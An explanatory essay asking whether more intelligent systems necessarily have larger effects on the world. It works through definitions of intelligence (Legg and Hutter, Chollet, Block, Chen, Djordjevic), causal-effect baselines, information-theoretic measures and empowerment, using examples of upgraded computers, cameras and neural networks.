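# Does greater intelligence mean greater causal impact?

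## What does the claim that smarter things have bigger effects say?

Intelligence can be provisionally defined as what lets a system find good answers or actions across many different problems. Causal impact is how much a thing changes the world around it. Everyday speech often conflates the two. A "smart" phone does more than a plain one, and people call someone who changed history a genius. Whether intelligence and impact must rise together depends partly on definitions, since only some definitions of intelligence mention results in the world. It also depends on facts about people, machines and other species. The answer is important for artificial intelligence because forecasters often infer how much future systems will change the world directly from how intelligent those systems will be.

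### The argument

The case for a tight link can start from ordinary upgrades. The wording below is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author.

1. A faster computer, a sharper camera and a larger neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) are each smarter than the older model.
2. Each makes more difference to what happens than the older model did.
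3. Nothing else that the three upgrades share explains why people call all of them smarter.
4. So intelligence is, or always goes with, the size of a thing's effects.

People who reason this way would probably leave the third premise unspoken, but the argument depends on it. The computer gained speed, the camera gained resolution and the network gained connections. These are different improvements, but they are supposed to be alike in that the improved thing makes a bigger difference.

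Some published claims come close to parts of this one. In *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. He added that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that equal steps in intelligence multiply the value by larger and larger factors. Together the two statements imply that value eventually grows faster than spending. However, both are only about AI, and Altman treats value as something that intelligence produces.

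A formula that puts effects inside the definition comes from Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, which sets

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

Here χ is intelligence, W is the physical work that a system's actions set off in its surroundings beyond what would have happened anyway, and I is the information that the system processes irreversibly, by merging states it could previously tell apart. Because χ is the ratio of W to I, increasing W while I stays the same raises χ, but doubling both leaves it unchanged. Even under this definition, intelligence is closer to efficiency than to total effect.

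### What counts as an effect

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has an example that can introduce most of the terms. A visitor to an unfamiliar city has a flight to catch, and a local friend offers to drive.

The *causal effect* of the drive is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which is the *baseline*. If the visitor would otherwise have missed the plane, the

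 effect is that they caught it, but if they would have taken a taxi instead, the effect is that they saved the fare. *Impact* is the total size of all the effects a thing has actually had, wanted or unwanted. The drive's effects could include getting the visitor to the airport, burning fuel and soaking a cyclist at a puddle.

Only the arrival is a *directed effect*, one that the friend selected because of where it leads. Yudkowsky built the example to show how odd such effects are. The visitor cannot predict a single turn of the route but can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. The visitor would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of town, whereas nobody could have predicted the wet cyclist that way.

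*Capability* is what a system can do on a stated kind of task, whether or not it ever does it. The friend is still able to drive across the city on days spent at home. *Power* is the range and size of the effects an agent could have if it chose, given its position, resources and allies. A second friend who drives just as well but owns no car has the same capability and less power.

When people compare intelligence in everyday life, they are often comparing capability. The blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* says that calling Einstein more intelligent than a toddler means he is better at arithmetic, word problems, riddles and reading, and quicker to learn mechanical principles. This list compares their ability at tasks, not how much Einstein changed the world.

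Intelligence is easy to confuse with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had described power. He argues that real-world power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from clever scheming.

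Researchers measure effects against different baselines. Fagan replaces the agent with a passive object that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, and starts those surroundings from the same physical state, so that the agent isn't credited with an avalanche that would have happened anyway. *Causal Geometry* (2020), a paper on the mathematics of cause and effect, allows an action to be compared with either its absence or the average result of every action under consideration. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade AI agents by how far they shift an environment from its baseline state. Agents at the lowest level can only observe. Agents at higher levels can make small changes, usually local and temporary, and those higher still can make lasting changes across several systems, which may settle into an equilibrium that would not have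 arisen naturally. The second premise of the argument uses the older model as its baseline, and a new camera may differ only slightly from last year's camera even if it differs enormously from a bare wall.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Some measures of causal effect use units from information theory, such as the *bit*. One bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit, because it reduces two possibilities to one. Learning how two fair coins landed gives two bits, because it reduces four possibilities to one.

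*Entropy* is the average number of bits still missing. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This gives 1 bit for the fair coin. It gives about 0.47 bits for a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, because someone who guesses "heads" without looking will usually be right.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing another. If someone looks at the fair coin and always reports the result correctly, their report gives you 1 bit about the coin. If they say "heads" whatever the result, it gives you none. If they are wrong one time in ten, you are still missing 0.47 bits after hearing the report, so it gives you 0.53 bits.

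This quantity is the same in both directions, so you learn as much about the call from seeing the coin as you learn about the coin from hearing the call. To measure causation, someone has to set the coin. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) puts a system into each of its possible states in turn, observes what follows, and takes the mutual information between the settings and the results. The effect of any one setting is then how far its results depart from the average over all settings. If the caller is truthful, setting the coin to heads changes the call from fifty-fifty to a certain "heads", which is an effect of 1 bit. The effect would still be 1 bit if the call launched a rocket, because bits measure how precisely a cause determines the outcome, not how large the outcome is.

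### Four readings of the conclusion

"Intelligence is, or always goes with, the size of a thing's effects" is at least two claims joined by an "or", and "goes with" can run in either direction. A milder version of the thought is also common. That makes four readings:

- Identity: intelligence is effect size, and the two expressions name one quantity.
- Guarantee: more intelligence always brings more effect.
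- Evidence: more effect always shows more intelligence.
- Tendency: other things equal, more intelligence tends to bring more effect.

A single pair of things could refute any of these readings except the tendency reading, if it is the right kind of pair.

| What someone would have to find | Identity | Guarantee | Evidence | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally intelligent things with unequal effects | refuted | stands | refuted | stands |
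| Two unequally intelligent things with equal effects | refuted | refuted | stands | stands |
| A more intelligent thing with smaller effects than a less intelligent one | refuted | refuted | refuted | stands |

Even a perfect match between intelligence and effects would not establish the identity reading, since two distinct things can go together, as a candle's light and heat do. The identity reading also makes some explanations empty. If intelligence is effect size, then "the new camera makes a bigger difference because it is smarter" means only that it makes a bigger difference because it makes a bigger difference. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the word in general, arguing that deleting "by using its superhuman intelligence" from a sentence about what an AI will do leaves the prediction unchanged. One reader replied that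 the word does have content, because attributing General Lee's victories to intelligence denies that he won through overwhelming numbers, luck or better technology. That reply works only if intelligence is something other than the victories.

A large effect that came from one of the same rivals, such as numbers, luck or equipment, would count against the evidence reading. Another reader in that discussion imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and claims to be a genius. On average, one in sixteen generals with no special skill would do this by chance. If a general either always wins or has a 50 percent chance in each battle, and we began by thinking these equally likely, the four victories should make us about 94 percent confident of skill. If only one general in a hundred has such skill, they should make us only about 14 percent confident. So effects can be evidence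 of intelligence, sometimes strong evidence, but this doesn't show that they always are, which the evidence reading requires.

The tendency reading is harder to refute and has to be stated more carefully. Unless its defenders say in advance which "other things" must be equal, they can explain away any counterexample afterwards. A fair list would include position, resources, allies, the task and the time allowed. Once the list is fixed, the reading fails if the more intelligent member of a matched pair has no greater effect on average, across enough pairs to even out luck. A raw correlation between intelligence and effect would not be enough to confirm the reading. Newer computers are faster, for example, but there are also more of them and they are connected to more things, and any of these changes could explain their larger effects.

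### Why the link looks plausible

*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, makes a vivid case for a link between intelligence and causal impact. It describes life five million years ago as an arms race of teeth, claws, shells and venom. The ancestors of human beings, which it calls the "Squishy Things", had no armor, claws or poison, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. Their bodies couldn't produce the steel needed to cut stone or get nearly hot enough to melt metal. An observer judging by bodies would have dismissed them, but their descendants tamed fire, cultivated wheat, cured smallpox, built airplanes and left footprints on the Moon.

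Muscle and natural weapons cannot explain human success in this story, because humans had less of both than their rivals, and the achievements are too varied for each to have come from a separate instinct. Yudkowsky concludes that humans achieved all of it through one ability, searching through chains of cause and effect for a path to a distant goal. In the terms above, these are mostly directed effects, since achievements like reaching the Moon have to be pursued deliberately.

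Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the point in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They are deliberately comparing species. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the same supplement, they accept that "nerds" do not run the world, but by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, including charisma. A gap that large could make a very large difference in effects even if the small gaps between people made little or none.

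A different essay with the same title as Yudkowsky's, *The Power of Intelligence*, observes that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. This assumption is about what such a system could do, and it goes well beyond what the Moon landing supports.

The Moon story also leaves open how to divide the credit. Getting from the savanna to the Moon took an enormous number of people over a very long time, with each generation starting from the tools and knowledge of the one before. Yudkowsky's essay addresses part of this. He answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by saying that guns did not grow on trees, and the question of where an AI would get money by saying that humans imagined money into existence. On this view, intelligence made tools and institutions, so it should get credit for their effects. The tendency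 reading works against giving it that credit, because it compares effects with "other things equal". Holding tools, money and allies fixed leaves out whatever intelligence achieves by acquiring them, but letting them vary may make a dull heir to a fortune seem highly intelligent because of what the money does.

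## Do the main definitions of intelligence include effects on the world?

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence. A definition can require an actual effect on the world, as the definition of "bestseller" requires sales. It can also describe what would happen under certain conditions. For example, a glass is fragile if it would shatter when dropped, even if no one ever drops it. Other definitions, such as that of "triangular", don't include effects at all.

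Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully. Fragility is also a disposition. A glass that has never broken can still be fragile, because it would break if it fell. Likewise, an intelligent agent would succeed at a task if it wanted to do it and conditions allowed. A student who is good at math could solve problems they have never seen, and a talented tennis player could play matches that never take place. On this view, something can be highly intelligent without having had any effects yet.

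### Goal achievement

Most published definitions fit this pattern. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy of them in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, and all eighteen describe an ability, a capacity or a capability.

The definitions differ more over what the ability is for. The psychologist Lewis Terman mentioned only abstract thinking. The *Encyclopedia Britannica* wrote of adapting to the environment, including by changing it. Howard Gardner's definition includes creating products that a culture values, so it depends partly on other people's reactions. Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, and his examples were getting good grades and becoming a basketball player, actress or musician. Achieving these goals could change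 the world by very different amounts. J. A. Horst's "performance intelligence", which is a system's successful performance in a complicated environment, is one of the few definitions to name a result rather than an ability.

Legg and Hutter condensed the collection into one line, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. Then Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the line into a formula. In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one example the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent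 agent will notice and change its guess. The formula combines the agent's results across environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's *universal intelligence*.
- π is its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, the rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
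- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealized general-purpose computer.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit program has 1/32,768, so the full reward in the second adds about as much to the score as a thousandth of the full reward in the first. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nobody can compute K exactly, so they offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

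Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score. Chess is a single environment with a fairly long description, and Deep Blue could do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a trivial learning program that records which rewards followed which actions, repeats the most successful action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The trivial program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. But Deep Blue became world famous by beating Garry Kasparov, while the trivial program has probably had no effect outside classrooms. Under this definition, the more intelligent of two things can have a much smaller effect, which refutes every reading of the claim except the tendency reading.

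Another of their examples shows that a good choice can have a bad outcome. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time, but in this game the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who has not spotted the pattern might say no and survive by "dumb luck". The first player still scores higher on average under the formula, because a program for the deadly game has to specify the gun and the round, which makes it longer than a program for the harmless game and gives it less weight.

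Reward also doesn't measure the size of an agent's effects. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so every policy succeeds there without making any difference. An environment could even reward an agent for leaving a nature reserve alone.

### A system in a box

Suppose someone takes a computer running a high-scoring policy, cuts its cables and locks it in a steel box. It now has almost no effect on the rest of the world beyond giving off a little heat. The policy is a rule for responding to every possible history, including histories that never happen. The box doesn't change that rule, the environments in E or their weights, so every term in the sum stays the same, and so does the score. If the owner later connected the computer to a thousand factories, its effects would multiply, but its score still wouldn't change.

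This result is less strange than it may look. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. They point out that a server running a language model would fail at everything in a desert without power. Calling it unintelligent for that reason would be as unfair as a dolphin faulting humans for performing badly in the sea.

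Barack and Jaegle would object that this argument treats the agent and its surroundings as separable. They compare intelligence to the disposition to light a bulb, which a battery, a wire and a socket have only together. They argue that intelligence likewise belongs to an agent in a context, which may include tools, language and other people. If they are right, the steel box breaks up the system that had the intelligence, as cutting the wire would, rather than just hiding the computer's intelligence.

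Even on their account, a system can be intelligent without having effects. A working flashlight in a drawer, with its battery, wire and socket in place, keeps its disposition to shine even if nobody ever switches it on. Similarly, an expert with a full library and an able staff can be intelligent without having any clients.

### Who chooses the weights?

Universal intelligence does depend on one thing outside the agent, the reference machine. The choice of machine hardly matters for the complexity of a long string of symbols. Any general-purpose computer can run a program that translates for any other, so switching machines changes the complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no comparable guarantee holds for intelligence scores.

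Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing", and constructs a reference machine that gives enormous weight to one environment. This environment gives rewards normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives none after the first departure from it. On a machine built this way for "do nothing", doing nothing scores close to the maximum. They also showed that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on a different one. They consider these machines unnatural, but in 2015 nobody had a principled way to say which machine is natural. One attempt, which averaged over machines according to how easily they simulate each other, had failed because no stable average exists.

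Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any weighting of goals and environments could avoid being arbitrary.

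These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rank two agents, but they don't make actual effects part of the definition. Changing the reference machine only replaces one average over hypothetical environments with another.

### Learning efficiency

Measuring success has a further drawback. A programmer can buy success at almost any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and a high score may then reflect the programmer's work. For this reason Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. With slightly simplified notation, his formula is

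$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

T is a task, and "Avg" takes the average over a chosen range, or scope, of tasks. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and P is its probability. GD, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution must go beyond what the system started with and what would have been enough in training. Priors are the share of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training.

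Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, with equal generalization difficulty and priors of 0.1 each, but one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.5. Priors plus experience, the denominator in this measure, total 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. Once trained, both will do the task equally well and may have identical effects.

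Chollet writes that "high skill is not high intelligence." He attributes intelligence to the training method that produces game-playing networks, and skill to the finished network that plays a particular game. This complicates the argument about upgrades, which began with a larger neural network making a bigger difference to the world. Chollet would look for intelligence in the process that trained that network, not in the network itself.

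Effects on the world could still influence the measure through ω, the value an evaluator gives each task. If the evaluator based that value on how much solving the task would change the world, the measure would favor systems that quickly learn high-impact skills, but it wouldn't count any impact they had actually had.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because someone has to choose the scope and the values. He argues that human intelligence is general only within limits. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

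*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a system's score on ARC-AGI, the abstract puzzles Chollet designed to test his definition, might mostly measure the system's skill at that kind of puzzle.

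One extension does include an actual outcome. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency in living things, divides the competence a system gains by the data, energy, development and time the gain required. It then multiplies the result by the system's *viability*, meaning how well it maintains the conditions of its own existence. A system that learns fast but fails to keep itself alive therefore scores low. But staying alive is mainly an effect on oneself, and a creature can do it without changing its surroundings much.

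### Prediction and adaptation

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) proposes the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen adds the second part because prediction alone doesn't explain how forecasts connect to behavior. For example, someone could foresee a market crash without knowing how to respond to it.

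Before making this proposal, Chen argues against defining intelligence as adaptation to the environment. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, 56 percent of respondents endorsed the AI researcher Pei Wang's version of that definition, more than endorsed any of the eight alternatives. But the definition seems to include far too much. Bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several host species, and tardigrades (microscopic animals also called water bears) survive freezing and high pressure. Migrating birds are also well adapted, but partly because of inherited instincts. Chen also includes jumping spiders, which hunt different prey with different movements, but this example is weaker because that flexibility looks like a modest kind of intelligence.

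Chen adds that adaptation means coping with the environment as it is now, so the definition undervalues planning for changes that haven't happened. Wang could answer some of this by pointing out that his definition covers only systems that process information, and that it concerns how they use limited knowledge and resources, whether or not they succeed. Chen concludes more broadly that successful adaptation results from intelligence, so observers can use it to infer how intelligent something is. Impact could also be a result of intelligence, and therefore evidence of it, without being part of the definition.

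The Extended Predictive Hypothesis refers to the ability to get benefits, not to benefits actually gained. How close this comes to actual effects depends on what the ability includes. Suppose two investors make identical forecasts and know equally well how to use them, but only one has money. If the ability to benefit includes having the money, the rich investor is more intelligent, and the definition includes part of what this discussion calls power. If it includes only knowing what to do, the two are equally intelligent, even though only the rich one might move markets.

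### Reach across environments

Capability and efficiency can also come apart within one system, which may be highly capable but a wasteful learner, or efficient but narrow. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, therefore measures them on separate axes. The measure of capability is *adaptive reach*:

$$A(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\left[S_e(\pi)\right]$$

Here π is again the system, but μ is now a probability distribution over environments. Each e is one environment drawn from that distribution, S is the probability that the system achieves its goal or stays viable there, and 𝔼 denotes the average over environments. If a system faces three equally likely environments and has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its reach is 0.6.

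The efficiency axis is the amount of useful information a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control whatever matters for its goal. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on this axis, but its reach can stay high.

Djordjevic illustrates both axes with three simple agents. Each agent sees two bits in each of eight training rounds. One bit determines which action is safe, and the other is noise. The first agent learns the rule and stores only the relevant bit. The second memorizes the safe action for each of the four combinations of bits, and the third stores only the noise bit.

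| Agent | Training accuracy | Useful information | Minimum energy dissipated | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 100% | 1 bit | 16 units | 1.00 |
| Memorizer | 100% | 1 bit | 24 units | 0.54 |
| Noise memorizer | 50% | 0 bits | 16 units | 0.00 |

The first two agents both have perfect records in training. The difference in reach appears only when Djordjevic estimates how they would do in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of noise. Reach, like universal intelligence, therefore concerns more than what a system has achieved.

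The choice of μ determines how much a system's reach depends on its actual surroundings. If μ covers a wide range of environments fixed in advance, locking the system in a box leaves its reach unchanged. If μ put all its weight on the system's actual surroundings, reach would be its chance of success there, and the box could reduce that to zero. Even then, threading a needle would count for as much as ending a famine, because S measures only whether the system succeeds. Djordjevic also says that a system can have a large causal impact while being short-sighted or destroying itself, and contrasts this approach with Fagan's, which puts outward effects in the numerator.

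### Block's lookup table

Some philosophers also reject defining intelligence by what a system would do. The best-known argument comes from Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper about the Turing test. In that test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first puts the idea behind the test in its most defensible form, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the other party types. He says "capacity" because a paralyzed person may no longer be disposed to respond but could if their body worked, rather like the computer in the box.

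He then describes a machine with this capacity. Programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

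The machine could carry on any hour-long conversation, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all of the cleverness belongs to its programmers. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until someone finds out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the table. If the claim is about what "intelligence" means, one conceivable machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent is enough to refute it. The table would be far too large to build. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A critic could add a condition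 that intelligent systems must avoid such an explosion of possibilities, but Block points out that this would concede his main point, because the condition is about what goes on inside the system.

Block's answer works for the meaning of "intelligence", but the size of the table still matters when we use behavior as evidence. No table that large can exist, so any real system that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject must be using a more efficient method, and we can learn a good deal from its behavior. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even the conceptual point, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes.

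A table like this would score differently under the other definitions. Leike and Hutter proved that a long enough table of what any agent would do in its first several steps can get arbitrarily close to that agent's universal intelligence score. The table would score very low under Chollet's formula, because it contains the whole solution from the start and the machine learns nothing. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, well enough that a chosen set of judges can't tell the new from the given beyond a set tolerance. Systems that rely on memorization, like the table, can qualify, and so can a model that never learns anything further. The definition requires no goal and no influence on an environment, so a program that makes convincing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli would count even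 if it deleted each one before anybody saw it.

Block's machine could have exactly the same effects on the people it talks to as an intelligent person who would type exactly the same replies. If Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, this refutes both the identity reading and the guarantee reading.

### What the definitions settle

| Definition | How effects enter | What happens if someone locks the system in a box |
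|---|---|---|
| Horst: successful performance | As an actual outcome | Intelligence falls if the box prevents success |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | As the reward a policy would earn | No change |
| Chollet: learning efficiency | As the skill that training would produce | No change |
| Chen: prediction and benefit | As benefits the system could get | Depends on whether the means to act count |
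| Djordjevic: adaptive reach | As the chance of success in chosen environments | No change if the choice is broad and fixed |
| Block: inner process | Not enough, whether actual or possible | No change |
| Ng: producing examples of a concept | Not at all | No change |

None of these definitions equates intelligence with total impact. Those based on actual success come closest, but they make it true by definition only that more intelligent systems succeed more. They are also open to the objection that Stalin would then count as a genius. Measures such as optimization power and Fagan's causal work per unit of information include results more directly.

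Under definitions by which putting a system in a box doesn't change its intelligence, the identity, guarantee and evidence readings are all false. A more intelligent system in a box can have less effect than a less intelligent one outside it, and no survey or experiment is needed to establish this.

Whether more intelligent agents tend to have larger effects on the world remains open, although universal intelligence makes something similar true by definition. An agent with a higher score earns more reward on average across the weighted environments. Concluding that it would also have larger effects in the actual world requires two further assumptions, that its success in those environments carries over to this one and that its goals require large changes. The agent in the nature reserve could satisfy the first and still earn its full reward by changing nothing.

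## How large are the effects of a computer, a camera and a neural network?

Whether more intelligent agents tend to have larger effects depends partly on what "larger" means. One kind of measure is how much an outcome changes, in kilowatts, dollars or lives. Another is how many outcomes an agent can choose among. These can rank the same two devices in opposite orders, and neither gives a simple answer for the upgraded computer, camera and neural network in the original argument.

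### Amounts and choices

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) sets out an account of causation that has become dominant in philosophy. One variable causes another if an intervention that changed the first would also change the second. The intervention need not be practical, so the Moon causes the tides because moving it would alter them, even though nobody can move it. Observation without intervention can mislead. The streets near a stadium are usually full of traffic when the floodlights are on, but turning the lights on at three in the morning wouldn't bring any cars.

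The *difference under intervention* puts a number on this:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_0)]$$

Y is the outcome, and 𝔼 denotes its average. Judea Pearl's notation do(x) means that someone sets the cause to x rather than observing it at x. The baseline setting is x₀. If the floodlights use 500 kilowatts, switching them on rather than off raises the stadium's electricity use by 500 kilowatts. If a bad contact makes the switch fail one time in ten, the average difference is 450 kilowatts.

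The size of an effect is measured in the units of Y, so some comparisons are meaningless. If a keypad has eight keys that each put a different digit on a small display, pressing 8 rather than 1 changes the displayed number by seven. Nobody can say whether that is more or less than a difference of 500 kilowatts.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids the problem by ignoring amounts and counting distinguishable outcomes. It is the greatest number of bits that an agent's actions can carry into its later surroundings:

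$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is a later state, and I is the mutual information between A and S′. The maximum is over all p(a), the probabilities with which the agent might choose each action. When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. Someone at the stadium switch can produce two results and so has an empowerment of 1 bit, while someone at the keypad can produce eight and has 3 bits, even though the display uses less than a watt.

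The maximum matters because people don't always use everything a device offers. Someone who presses 1 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise sends 0.47 bits per press on average, while someone who presses all eight keys with equal frequency sends 3 bits. Empowerment is the highest possible figure, whatever the person at the keypad does. Empowerment can also grow with the time allowed. Setting the switch three times can produce eight different sequences of light and dark, which gives 3 bits if the whole sequence counts, but still 1 bit if only the final state counts.

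By this definition, two agents who can perform the same actions in the same place have the same empowerment, however different their intelligence. A toddler and a codebreaker at the keypad each have 3 bits. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress that the maximum is used to score a situation, not to predict what anyone in it will do.

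Yiu and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents who learn an accurate causal model of the world necessarily increase their empowerment. This makes sense if we count only the actions an agent knows how to use. A child who discovers that a stick moves whatever it touches can pull in a toy that was out of reach, and so has one more outcome to choose from. Such learning would connect intelligence to the range of an agent's possible effects, but not necessarily to their size, and power, as defined earlier, includes both.

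### Three upgrades

A camera has an extremely large effect if information received counts as an effect. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes an idealized sensor made of a million photodiodes, light detectors that are each either on or off. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so every frame of every movie ever made could put it in a different state. Each picture could therefore carry up to a million bits, compared with 3 for the keypad. Pictures of real scenes would carry far fewer, because neighboring photodiodes are usually in the same state.

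But these bits measure how much the scene affects the camera. Moving a chair in front of the lens changes the sensor's state, but tampering with the sensor's readings doesn't move the chair.

The sensor also does not select its states. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, calculates that a system with only one available action has 0 bits of empowerment, however active it looks. In another of his examples, an outside schedule determines what the system does, so its empowerment is again 0, but an analyst who mistakes the schedule for the system's own choices will calculate 1 bit. Crediting the camera with a million bits of influence would be the same mistake on a larger scale. The switch and the keypad do not select their states either, and their empowerment belongs to whoever presses them.

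| Device | Bits it can carry at once | Electricity it controls | Bits it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium switch | 1 | 500 kilowatts | 0 |
| Eight-key pad | 3 | Less than a watt | 0 |
| Camera sensor | Up to 1,000,000 | Less than a watt | 0 |

A new sensor with four million photodiodes can receive four times as many bits as the old one. It still has no goals and does not learn or predict, so it is no more intelligent under definitions based on any of these. The extra bits may not be useful, since television static would give the sensor more unpredictable detail than a human face would. In the related "noisy TV" problem in AI research, a program rewarded for gaining information gets stuck watching static.

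A sharper camera can still matter a great deal to whoever uses the pictures. A radiologist with better scans may find tumors they would otherwise have missed. They are more capable at this task because they have more information, but their intelligence hasn't changed. Barack and Jaegle, who attribute intelligence to an agent in a context, might instead say that the radiologist and the scanner together have become more intelligent.

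Suppose a company moves its payroll program to a processor that is twice as fast, so the program takes half an hour instead of an hour. The difference under intervention is 30 minutes if Y is the finishing time and zero if Y is the amount each employee receives. The machine could process twice as many payrolls in a day, but its answers are no better. Its universal intelligence is also unchanged, because Legg and Hutter's formula depends on which action follows which history, and the program still responds to the same records with the same payments.

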